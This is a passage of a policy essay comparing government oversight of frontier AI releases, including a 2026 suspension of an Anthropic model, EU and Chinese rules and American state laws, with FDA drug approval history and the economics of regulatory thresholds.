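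*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) lists several commitments that Anthropic made as the controls ended. The company would give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

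The common scale is directly relevant to the dispute because the two sides had disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. But nobody has shown that Fable itself was safer on 30 June than on 12 June. Anthropic's promises mostly concerned future models and closer cooperation.

### How the directive compares with a clinical hold

Like a clinical hold, the directive could take effect without notice. A government needs such a power when it believes people are in danger, but a company's options after a directive differ from its options after a clinical hold.

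The FDA must base a clinical hold on one of the grounds listed in its rules, whereas the Fable directive cited national security authorities. Export-control law gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over what threatens national security, and it doesn't specify how weak an AI model's safeguards must be to justify a directive. Anthropic could argue that the jailbreak was trivial, but it could not point to a published standard that Fable met.

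**Written reasons.** The FDA has 30 days to explain a hold in writing, and the directive lasted only 18, so a drug sponsor in Anthropic's place might also have had no written explanation by the time the matter ended. But the sponsor would have known that one was coming. Officials may have tried to settle the problem before issuing the directive, as the FDA usually does before a hold. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

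Unlike a drug sponsor responding to an FDA hold, Anthropic had no list of problems to answer and no known date by which the government had to reply. It still got its models back in much less than 111 days, the median for the 2013 holds that the FDA lifted within a year.

Like a drug sponsor, a company under export controls can appeal to a senior official, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies generally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still claim that the government violated its constitutional rights.

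Another dispute shows how long a court case might take. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In one, a judge temporarily blocked the label 17 days later and made the block permanent in August. In September an appeals court upheld a second version of the label, made under a different law (Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Even the temporary block took almost as long to get as the Fable suspension lasted, so Anthropic had good reason to negotiate.

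### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

The Trump administration needed only a request to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

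Both accounts could be true. Officials don't need to approve a release if they can choose the customers, and the June order invites developers to select trusted partners together with the government. OpenAI could formally have refused, but the administration had already used export controls on another developer, so it did not need to threaten OpenAI.

This kind of power is hard to check. A company that agrees to a government request has no decision to appeal, whereas a drug company that is refused approval gets a letter and has a right to a hearing. In the June report by Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies that fall out with it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives his warning some basis.

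### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that level or learning that it will. This can be long before release, but notification does not start a waiting period like the FDA's 30 days. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

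The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. Under Article 93 it can then request that the developer fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, it can hold talks with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. Commerce did not visibly do this with Anthropic's promises.

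A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion the year before, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine that large would hurt, though a very rich company might decide to pay it.

The developer has better procedural protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must give the exact grounds for a restriction and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, though it can act first in an emergency. EU courts can review the decision. Of the powers in the table, this one is closest to a clinical hold. However, a clinical hold usually comes before the first participant takes the drug, while the Commission will usually act on a model that people already use.

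### China

China has the only gate in the table that stays closed until officials act. Under its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The company assesses its own service and submits the results to the local cyberspace office, which checks them, often by using the service, and passes the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

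China's process is officially a filing, but it works more like an approval than an IND does, because a company cannot start if the regulator does not respond. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, and officials put the total above 700 a year later. Products that simply use an accepted model go through a lighter local registration.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes what companies must check:

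- **Training data.** Staff read at least 4,000 samples, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The company keeps at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

The two refusal figures cover opposite mistakes, refusing too little and refusing too much, so a model that refused everything would pass the first test and fail the second. These figures are more precise than anything the American government has published about its own review.

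The 31 risks are mostly about content and include threats to state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringements of other people's rights. A model that could break into a bank might pass if it gave acceptable answers to the test questions. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so this gate would not have prevented an accident during testing like the Hugging Face attack. China's example shows that a state can make hundreds of AI services wait for permission, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

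### American states

No US federal law regulates AI as a whole, and states have filled part of the gap, as the law firm Cravath explains in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not give officials the power to block a model's release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which few other laws cover. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1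 million for each violation. A developer could release a dangerous model and still comply with these provisions if it published a frank report about the model.

Cravath lists Illinois for its regulation of AI in hiring and recruitment. Such rules govern how employers use a tool and don't stop a developer from releasing the underlying model.

New York came closest to a ban. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have judged the risk first, but the attorney general could have challenged their judgement in court. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

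## Why would a developer and a regulator decide differently?

A developer and a regulator can agree on how dangerous an AI model is and still disagree about whether to release it, because they count different gains and losses. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much their conclusions can differ.

### Two thresholds

Suppose that a release would bring society $5 billion in benefits, of which the company would keep $2 billion. It might also cause a disaster costing $100 billion, of which the company would bear $10 billion through lawsuits and lost business.

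On average, the company gains from a release if $2 billion is more than the chance of disaster times $10 billion, so it releases the model if the chance is below 20% (2 ÷ 10). A regulator that weighs everyone's gains and losses compares $5 billion with the chance of disaster times $100 billion, so it allows the release only if the chance is below 5% (5 ÷ 100).

If the chance of disaster is 10%, the company expects to gain $2 billion and lose $1 billion, so it goes ahead, but society expects to gain $5 billion and lose $10 billion. The company can reach this decision without lying or making a mistake about the risk.

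The thresholds differ because the company keeps 40% of the benefit but bears only 10% of the harm. If it bore 40% of the harm, its threshold would also be 5%. If it kept 10% of the benefit and bore 40% of the harm, its threshold would fall to 1.25%, and society would miss out on useful products. A drug company whose patients gain much more than they pay may be in a similar position.

Larger disasters widen the gap, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the disaster cost $1 trillion and the company could still lose only $10 billion, the company's threshold would stay at 20% while the regulator's would fall to 0.5%.

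### Rivals and blame

A company will accept more risk if it fears losing customers to a rival. Suppose that holding the model back would cost it $1 billion in existing business as customers moved to a competitor. Releasing the model would then look $3 billion better than waiting, and the company's threshold would rise to 30%. The competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks address this kind of pressure.

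A company may also argue that its rival would cause the disaster anyway. Even if that is true, the rival would probably provide some of the benefit too. If half the harm and half the benefit would happen without the company's release, the regulator compares $2.5 billion with the chance of disaster times $50 billion, and its threshold is still 5%. The argument justifies a higher threshold only if the rival would supply a larger share of the danger than of the benefit, as a careless one might.

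A regulator with authority over both companies could reduce their fear of losing customers by waiting. If neither company may release its model until it passes, neither loses customers to the other while both wait. A rival in another country could still take their customers.

Regulators have their own bias, because people harmed by an approved product can blame the agency, while those a delayed product would have helped often never learn of it. Suppose officials count only a fifth of the benefit they delay. The highest chance of disaster they will accept then falls to 1%, and they refuse a release with a 3% chance, although society would gain $2 billion from it on average.

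| Who decides | Gain counted | Loss counted if disaster strikes | Releases if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $2 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| Company that fears a rival | $3 billion | $10 billion | 30% |
| Regulator that weighs everything | $5 billion | $100 billion | 5% |
| Regulator that fears blame | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, from a website critical of the agency, describes the FDA's review of genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. Henry Miller led the review team, which was ready to recommend approval after four months. He recalled that his supervisor agreed with the evidence but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one story from a critic, and the FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs quickly.

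Harm from a bad approval is also easier to count than harm from a late one. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found twice the usual rate of heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* reports that an FDA scientist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to people taking Vioxx instead of similar drugs. A critic of the agency estimated that the late arrival of a heart drug had led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting knew of no study confirming the figure.

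### Who controls the research

So far we have treated the chance of disaster as known. In practice, somebody has to estimate it, and the company usually pays for the research.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model this situation mathematically in *Research and the Approval Process*. In their model, a company earns the same profit from an approved product whether it is good or bad, while an evaluator, such as a doctor or an agency, gains if the product is good and loses if it is bad. The company pays for research, everyone sees the results, and each result raises or lowers the probability that the product is good. The company stops its research when it has enough evidence to win approval, or when the prospects are too poor to justify spending more.

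If the evaluator gains 2 from approving a good product and loses 3 from approving a bad one, it breaks even when the product has a 60% chance of being good.

Henry and Ottaviani compared three ways of dividing decision-making power between a company and an evaluator. Under company control, the company decides how much research to do and then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval. It stops as soon as the evidence reaches the evaluator's break-even point, because more research could only hurt its chances of approval. They compare this to the early twentieth century, when the American Medical Association judged drugs on whatever evidence companies presented.

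In another arrangement, the evaluator can keep asking for more research, and it sets a higher standard because it values the information and does not pay for it. The company then gives up sooner on doubtful products, including some good ones. This arrangement resembles the system that Congress created in 1938.

The evaluator can also fix its standard before the research begins, as the FDA has done since the 1962 reforms. Its best choice is a lower bar than it would later be tempted to demand, so that the company keeps investigating. Both sides are then better off than when the evaluator can keep asking for more. The secret standard for the American government's AI reviews works poorly here because a developer cannot plan its research around a bar it does not know.

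The choice between company control and a fixed standard depends on the cost of research and the harm from delay. Suppose 30 of 100 products are good, research is free, and delay does no harm. Under company control, an evaluator who breaks even when a product has a 60% chance of being good approves 50 products, 30 good and 20 bad. Under a fixed standard, research continues until it is clear which products are good, and the evaluator approves only those 30.

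If research is expensive, the company gives up on some good products under every arrangement, and it gives up earliest when the bar is highest. Company control can then be better for society, even though it lets more bad products through. The same is true if delay causes large enough losses, no matter how cheap the research is.

The model does not fit AI neatly. Testing an AI model usually costs much less than running clinical trials, which favours a standard set by the evaluator. Delay may cost more, because companies replace their models within weeks. But part of that cost is business lost to a rival, which hurts the company more than society.

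Even under company control, the evaluator in this model can refuse the product, so the result does not support letting a developer approve its own AI system. The evaluator also bears all the harm from a bad product, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people who had no say in whether to use the system.

### Making a useless drug a bad bet

A strict standard can also stop companies from testing products they know are bad. The FDA has long relied on a 5% threshold for statistical significance, which many call arbitrary. Kennedy-Shaffer (2017), in *When the Alpha is the Omega*, defended it as a useful tool. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, gave an economic reason for such a threshold.

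A sponsor that knows its drug does not work could still run a trial and hope for a lucky result. If the trial costs *c*, approval is worth *b* and a useless drug passes with probability *α*, the sponsor expects to receive *α* × *b*, so the trial loses money whenever *α* is less than *c* ÷ *b*. A regulator that sets *α* at or just below that level can therefore deter these sponsors without knowing who they are. Good drugs are more likely to pass, so their sponsors still find the trial worthwhile.

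Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimated the level for real drugs. An average phase 3 programme cost $119.2 million and an average approved drug earned a profit of about $802 million, and dividing the first by the second gives 14.9%. The profit figure is rough because he used average research spending per approved drug in its place. For the top tenth of drugs, whose sales were 5.5 times the average, the level falls to 2.7%.

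A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one pivotal trial by luck. On Tetenov's figures, a sponsor testing such a drug would spend $119 million for an expected return of about $20 million if the drug would earn average profits once approved. For a potential best-seller, the expected return would be about $110 million, so the sponsor would lose only a little on average. If the FDA required two successful trials, the expected return on the potential best-seller would fall below $3 million. A second trial therefore discourages bad applications as well as catching lucky results, which is an argument against making one trial the norm for the most profitable drugs.

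The cost of phase 2 trials further deters companies from testing ineffective drugs. A critic writing in The Cancer Letter imagined a company that started with 400 ineffective drugs. Phase 2 would eliminate 360 of them at a cost of $1.8 billion, and phase 3 trials of the other 40 would cost $880 million and produce one drug to sell. The company would need profits well above $2.5 billion from that drug. A best-seller might earn that much, but a company could hardly expect an ineffective drug to become one.

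The argument is weaker if the sponsor does not know whether its product works. In an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) showed that the deterrent still holds for such sponsors if profits do not rise too steeply with the product's quality, and gave an example where it fails. In the example, a product has a 90% chance of being bad and a 10% chance of being very good. Approval is worth nothing to the company if the product is bad and 10 if it is good, and the trial costs 0.5. The company expects a profit of 0.34 from the trial, while the regulator expects a loss of 0.06. AI companies competing for a few enormous prizes may be in a similar position.

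### When a test is cheap to repeat

A sponsor could also repeat a failed trial. Tetenov answers that if one attempt loses money on average, many attempts lose more. This argument holds only if the sponsor pays the full cost each time.

Many AI evaluations are cheap to repeat. Suppose a test costs $1 million to run, a release earns the company $2 billion, and a model that ought to fail passes 5% of the time. A single attempt returns $100 million on average. Twenty independent attempts cost $20 million and have a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. To deter the company, the regulator would have to cut the chance of an undeserved pass to 1 in 2,000 per attempt, and a test that strict would probably fail many safe models too.

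Other economic work supports this doubt. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) concludes that a good threshold discourages sponsors from searching for a favourable result "insofar as data collection is costly". Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, found that a regulator should tighten its standard for multiple tests more when extra tests add less to the cost of research. If ten tests cost the same as one, a regulator that accepts a 5% error rate overall might allow only 0.5% for each.

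An AI model tends to behave similarly when testers repeat a test, so a company would probably not rely on luck alone. It could adjust the model, its safeguards or the test conditions until the model passed. Some of these changes would make the model safer, while others would only help it pass that test.

Careless testing also has opposite effects in the two fields. A drug trial has to show that the drug works, so a small or sloppy trial makes approval less likely. Many AI tests look for dangerous abilities, so a small or sloppy test is more likely to miss them, and the model is more likely to pass. A drug sponsor therefore has a commercial reason to run a sensitive trial, while an AI developer may gain from an insensitive test.

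Tetenov's deterrent therefore fails if the developer can repeat its own tests cheaply and report only the last result. An outside body could restore some of it by running the tests itself, keeping the questions secret and recording every attempt. It could also impose a waiting period after each failure. If each week of delay cost the company $50 million, a four-week wait would raise the cost of a failed attempt from $1 million to $201 million, more than the $100 million the company could expect to gain from trying. But developers of safe models would also have to wait whenever a test wrongly failed their model.

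### What the regulator cannot see

Companies usually know more about their products than regulators do. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm has a better initial estimate of its product's quality than the regulator, and the regulator has a higher standard than the firm. The firm can run up to two experiments before submitting or withdrawing the product, and both sides see the results. The regulator considers the results and what the decision to continue reveals about the firm's private estimate.

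Suppose the regulator wants a quality score of at least 32%. One firm privately starts with an estimate of 30% and another with 20%. Each runs two experiments, one of which succeeds. The model's formula now gives estimates of 33% and 25%, so only the first product deserves approval, but the regulator sees the same record for both.

The regulator's best response in such cases is often to reject some of these applications at random. The risk of rejection discourages the weaker firm from applying every time, but the regulator also turns away some good products and approves some bad ones. It can keep out the worst products, but it cannot reliably stop those just below its standard. If it knew what the firm knew and could run its own experiments, it would make neither mistake.

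The main advantage of a developer-held gate is that the developer has the model, the test records and the people who built it, while an outside agency may see only what the developer shows it. Giving the agency access to the model before release narrows this gap.

Carpenter and Ting tested some of the model's predictions on FDA approvals, assuming that larger, more experienced firms could run experiments more cheaply. Of 1,071 drugs approved over about 25 years, 6.1% were later withdrawn in at least one other highly developed country. Among large firms' drugs with long development times, the model predicted fewer bad approvals as firms grew more experienced, and the withdrawal rate did fall, by about nine percentage points for a typical increase in experience. For drugs with short development times, the model predicted the reverse, but the evidence was weaker, and one of the tests used only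 18 drugs. These results support the model's account of how firms choose what to submit, but they do not measure how much harm the FDA's ignorance causes.

### Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce

A gate can also lead a company to do research it would otherwise skip. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company cares only about approval, so it does research only to persuade the evaluator. If the evaluator is already willing to approve the product, the company does no research.

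In the earlier release example, suppose the company puts the chance of disaster at 10%, and a test would show that the true figure is either 2% or 18%, with equal probability. The company would release the model in both cases, because both figures are below its 20% threshold, so the test is worth nothing to it. A regulator with a 5% threshold would allow the release at 2% and block it at 18%. Without the test, the regulator would have to block the model, and society would gain nothing. With the test, society would gain $3 billion half the time, or $1.5 billion on average. But the company would have no reason to pay for the test unless the regulator required it.

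Real companies have other reasons to test their products, such as avoiding lawsuits, reassuring customers and finding faults before their critics do. AI developers already test for dangers that no American law requires them to measure. But these reasons are weaker for a test whose only likely effect is to delay a release than for one whose results the company expects to use or publish.

Developers mostly produce the evidence that the gate-holder asks for. A drug sponsor that only needs to beat a placebo has less reason to compare its drug with the best existing treatment, although many doctors would find that comparison more useful. Sponsors also have less incentive to produce evidence after approval, and studies that the FDA requires at that stage often run late.

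### What companies publish

Because sponsors must send the FDA reports of all their studies, researchers can compare the agency's records with what companies tell everyone else.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and then searched for the published version of each trial. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

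A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the FDA's count 51% had. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective to doctors and patients than the full set of trials did. The drugs still beat a placebo overall, so the FDA had not approved useless treatments. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished studies or journals had rejected them.

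In 2022 Turner led a follow-up of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients. Again, the FDA judged half of them positive. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones. In the older group, they had accurately reported only about a tenth of the trials that had not succeeded. Journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by about half as much as before. Since 2007 American law has required companies to register many trials and post their results, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the journals still made the drugs look more effective than the FDA's reviews did.

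Companies have also been selective in what they disclose about refusals. In 2015, when most complete response letters were still confidential, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published a study in the *BMJ* of 61 letters the agency had sent between 2008 and 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements about the drugs' problems and looked for each one in the companies' press releases.

The press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. Thirty-two letters asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and press releases mentioned the request in 19 of those cases. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients taking the drug, and only one of the companies mentioned this publicly.

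A short announcement cannot cover every fault in a letter, so the 14% figure overstates how much important information the companies hid. Their silence about deaths is harder to excuse. Investors and patients who relied on the announcements could not have known what was missing. Lurie and colleagues could measure the omissions only because the FDA had written its own account, and outsiders who want to check an AI company's published test results usually have no independent record to compare them with.

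## What changed when drug makers lost the gate?

American drug makers once decided for themselves when a medicine was ready to sell, much as AI developers do today. Congress took that decision away in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. Researchers have argued ever since about what patients gained and lost.

### The laws of 1906 and 1938

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 regulated labels. Officials could test a medicine and prosecute a seller whose label was false, but by then the public was already taking it. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Clark Stanley, a showman who sold "Snake Oil Liniment" in the 1890s. Officials tested the liniment in 1916, found that it was mostly mineral oil, and fined him $20.

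In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Basic safety tests would have revealed the poison, but no law required the company to run any. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year.

Under the 1938 Act, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the application took effect and the company could begin selling the drug. Frances Kelsey, a doctor who joined the agency in 1960, said in an FDA oral history that reviewers received a reminder on the 59th day, and that she understood the agency had once accidentally cleared a drug by missing the deadline.

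The Act did not require companies to show that a drug worked. The FDA did consider effectiveness when it judged lifesaving drugs, because a literal reading of "safe" would have forced it to ban insulin, but it could not demand evidence of it. The Act also let companies distribute unapproved drugs for research by "qualified" investigators. According to Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, practically nobody supervised those tests.

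| | Before 1938 | 1938 to 1962 | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in people | Company decides | Company decides, using "qualified" investigators | Company files its plans, and the FDA can stop the trial |
| Sale | Company decides | Drug proceeds unless the FDA objects in time | Drug waits until the FDA approves it |
| Proof of safety | None | Company must supply it | Company must supply it |
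| Proof that the drug works | None | None | Company must supply it |

### Thalidomide in the United States

Thalidomide was a German sleeping pill that had been on sale in Europe since 1957. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month, and her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

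All three reviewers found faults in the application. The chemist, who knew German, spotted mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed very little of the drug, so their tolerance of large doses might be weak evidence of safety. Kelsey, who judged the human studies, thought many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to science. The reviewers declared the application incomplete, which kept it from taking effect, and found it deficient again when Merrell resubmitted it.

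Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage while taking thalidomide. Merrell's representative had known of the report but had not told her. She reasoned that a drug that harmed an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus, and asked what was known about its use in pregnancy. Merrell was unwilling to run a study but offered to add a warning to the label.

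The company was in a hurry because sedatives sold best at Christmas. It had missed the Christmas of 1960 and was about to miss another when, on 30 November 1961, it told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug. Doctors had linked the drug to babies born with missing or severely deformed limbs. Javorsky estimates that 10,000 or more children were affected worldwide.

Kelsey admitted that the news of the deformities surprised her. She had held the drug back because nobody had shown that it was safe, and the 1938 Act let her do so by putting the burden of proof on the company. But the Act also let a drug through if reviewers failed to object in time, so the outcome depended on a reviewer who kept objecting. Seidman attributes that outcome to a mixture of luck and "dedication and courage" that no system should expect every time.

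Meanwhile, Merrell was giving the drug away. Kelsey had asked for a list of the doctors testing it and received 30 or 40 names. When the FDA demanded a complete list in April 1962, it had more than 1,000. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* put the number at 1,231, up from earlier estimates of about 100. Merrell had told many of these doctors that the drug would soon be on the market and that they did not need to bother much with records.

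According to Seidman, the company distributed over 2.5 million tablets, about 20,000 patients received the drug, and doctors reported that 624 of them were pregnant. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients the pills were experimental. The FDA traced deformities in ten babies to the American supplies and in at least seven more to tablets obtained abroad. Kelsey thought the count was incomplete because records were poor and some damaged pregnancies would have ended before anyone noticed.

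The casual distribution also hid evidence. A German doctor investigating the deformities wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen similar cases, and only one, in Cincinnati, had. He had been led to believe that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he reasoned that it could not be the cause, because there would have been cases everywhere. In fact, Cincinnati was Merrell's home city, and one of the company's investigators had delivered deformed babies.

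Merrell's first warning letter, in December 1961, went only to the doctors named in its application, and the others did not hear until February or March. The company reported on 20 July 1962 that it had finished recalling the drug, almost eight months after the news from Germany.

### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on companies that sold drugs of doubtful value at high prices. After the *Washington Post* reported on Kelsey's refusal, Congress passed the bill unanimously and almost at once. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubted that Congress would have acted without thalidomide.

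The 1962 amendments removed the deadline after which a drug could go on sale by default. They required substantial evidence that a drug works, a standard that still applies. They also gave the FDA control over trials by requiring companies to submit their animal data and trial plans before testing a drug on people. Senator Jacob Javits added a late amendment that required doctors to get patients' consent before giving them an experimental drug.

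These changes addressed different problems. The 1938 Act had already kept thalidomide off the American market, so the new rules on sale would not have changed Kelsey's decision. The controls on trials dealt with what had gone wrong in the United States. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from Kefauver's older complaint about wasted money. It probably added the most to the cost of developing a drug, because it requires large controlled trials.

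Seidman illustrates the growth in paperwork with applications from one company, Parke-Davis. It submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### The Drug Efficacy Study

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938. This made it possible to see what companies had been selling when they didn't have to prove that their drugs worked.

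The FDA lacked the staff to check old drugs while also reviewing new ones, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which expected to cover 3,000 to 4,000 drugs. The Academy divided the work among panels of specialists in fields such as pain relief, heart disease, skin disease and dentistry. The National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969) lists the panels and their general advice on each type of drug. Companies sent in their evidence, and the panels rated each claim on a scale that included "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "ineffective". Pills that combined several ingredients without good reason got a separate rating.

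The panels reviewed about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, they reported that the evidence and the claims on the labels were generally poor.

The FDA then made its own decisions, and by 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 (about 31%) not effective, with 167 cases still pending. It had cleared each of those products at least three years before the study began, and some more than twenty years before.

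A product failed if the FDA found that it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, a standard its maker had not had to meet when the product first went on sale. Some failed products may therefore have worked, and some makers may have judged that a new trial of an old drug would cost more than the drug earned. Still, almost a third failed, a share large enough to suggest that doctors and patients had not weeded out the weak drugs by experience.

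A finding against one product also applied to its copies. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that an even larger number of identical or similar drugs had reached the market without FDA clearance. Once the agency classified the original as lacking evidence, it could treat the copies as unapproved new drugs.

Removing a drug took far longer than keeping one out. Its manufacturer could ask for a hearing and, unlike the maker of a new drug, keep selling until the FDA reached a final decision. The agency's latest decision, on pills that combine oestrogen with androgen, came in May 2026, sixty years after the study began. Five cases are still open, including one on amphetamines.

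### Fewer new drugs

The economist Peltzman examined the possible drawbacks of the change. From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. Other new products, mainly combinations of old ingredients, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

Some of this might have happened anyway, since the number of new chemical entities had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law changed. Peltzman therefore modeled the pre-1962 market, in which companies develop more drugs when doctors write more prescriptions and when patients spend more on doctors. The model accounted for the drop between 1959 and 1962. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new entities a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole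 difference to the amendments.

He then asked whether the missing drugs would have been any good. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, he argued, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little change, so he concluded that little money had been wasted. He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on useless drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on every drug purchase.

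His argument depends on doctors noticing when a drug fails. Seidman points out that doctors who don't run controlled experiments generally learn little from experience, because patients often recover on their own. The Drug Efficacy Study supports this objection, since hundreds of products without good evidence of efficacy were still on sale years after launch. So steady demand for a drug might mean that it worked, or only that nobody could tell it didn't.

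Peltzman checked his result against expert ratings from hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, compared with 31% in the FDA's study. But Peltzman counted only new ingredients, while the FDA's study also included combinations, which made up most new products and had their own failing rating. The amendments seem to have removed many poor combinations along with a good number of useful new ingredients.

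Whether the law caused the whole decline is another question. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman's model left out everything that affected the supply of new drugs, so any other change after 1962 would show up as an effect of the law. They listed several candidates:

- Companies might already have made the easy discoveries during the 1950s.
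- Thalidomide might have made doctors slower to prescribe new drugs, and companies slower to risk their reputations on them, whatever the FDA did.
- Better methods of detecting harm might have made testing more expensive, and careful companies would have adopted them anyway.

The FDA preferred another explanation, that only trivial new drugs had disappeared and the number of important ones had held steady. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this, since most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline. New chemical entities introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced from 1967 to 1971.

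Comparing the United States with Britain helps to separate the explanations, because a worldwide shortage of ideas would have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 new chemical entities for every one in Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971. If American introductions would otherwise have followed the British trend, the amendments explain most of the American decline. However, the early figure covers only two years. Companies in Britain may also have dropped some drugs because they could no longer afford to develop them for the American market too, in which case the true effect of the amendments is larger.

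### The drug lag and beta-blockers

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them, and surveyed doctors in both countries. Britain had received many more of them or received them sooner, a difference that became known as the drug lag. British doctors valued the drugs that Americans lacked. Most American doctors had not heard of these drugs, but those who had generally wanted them.

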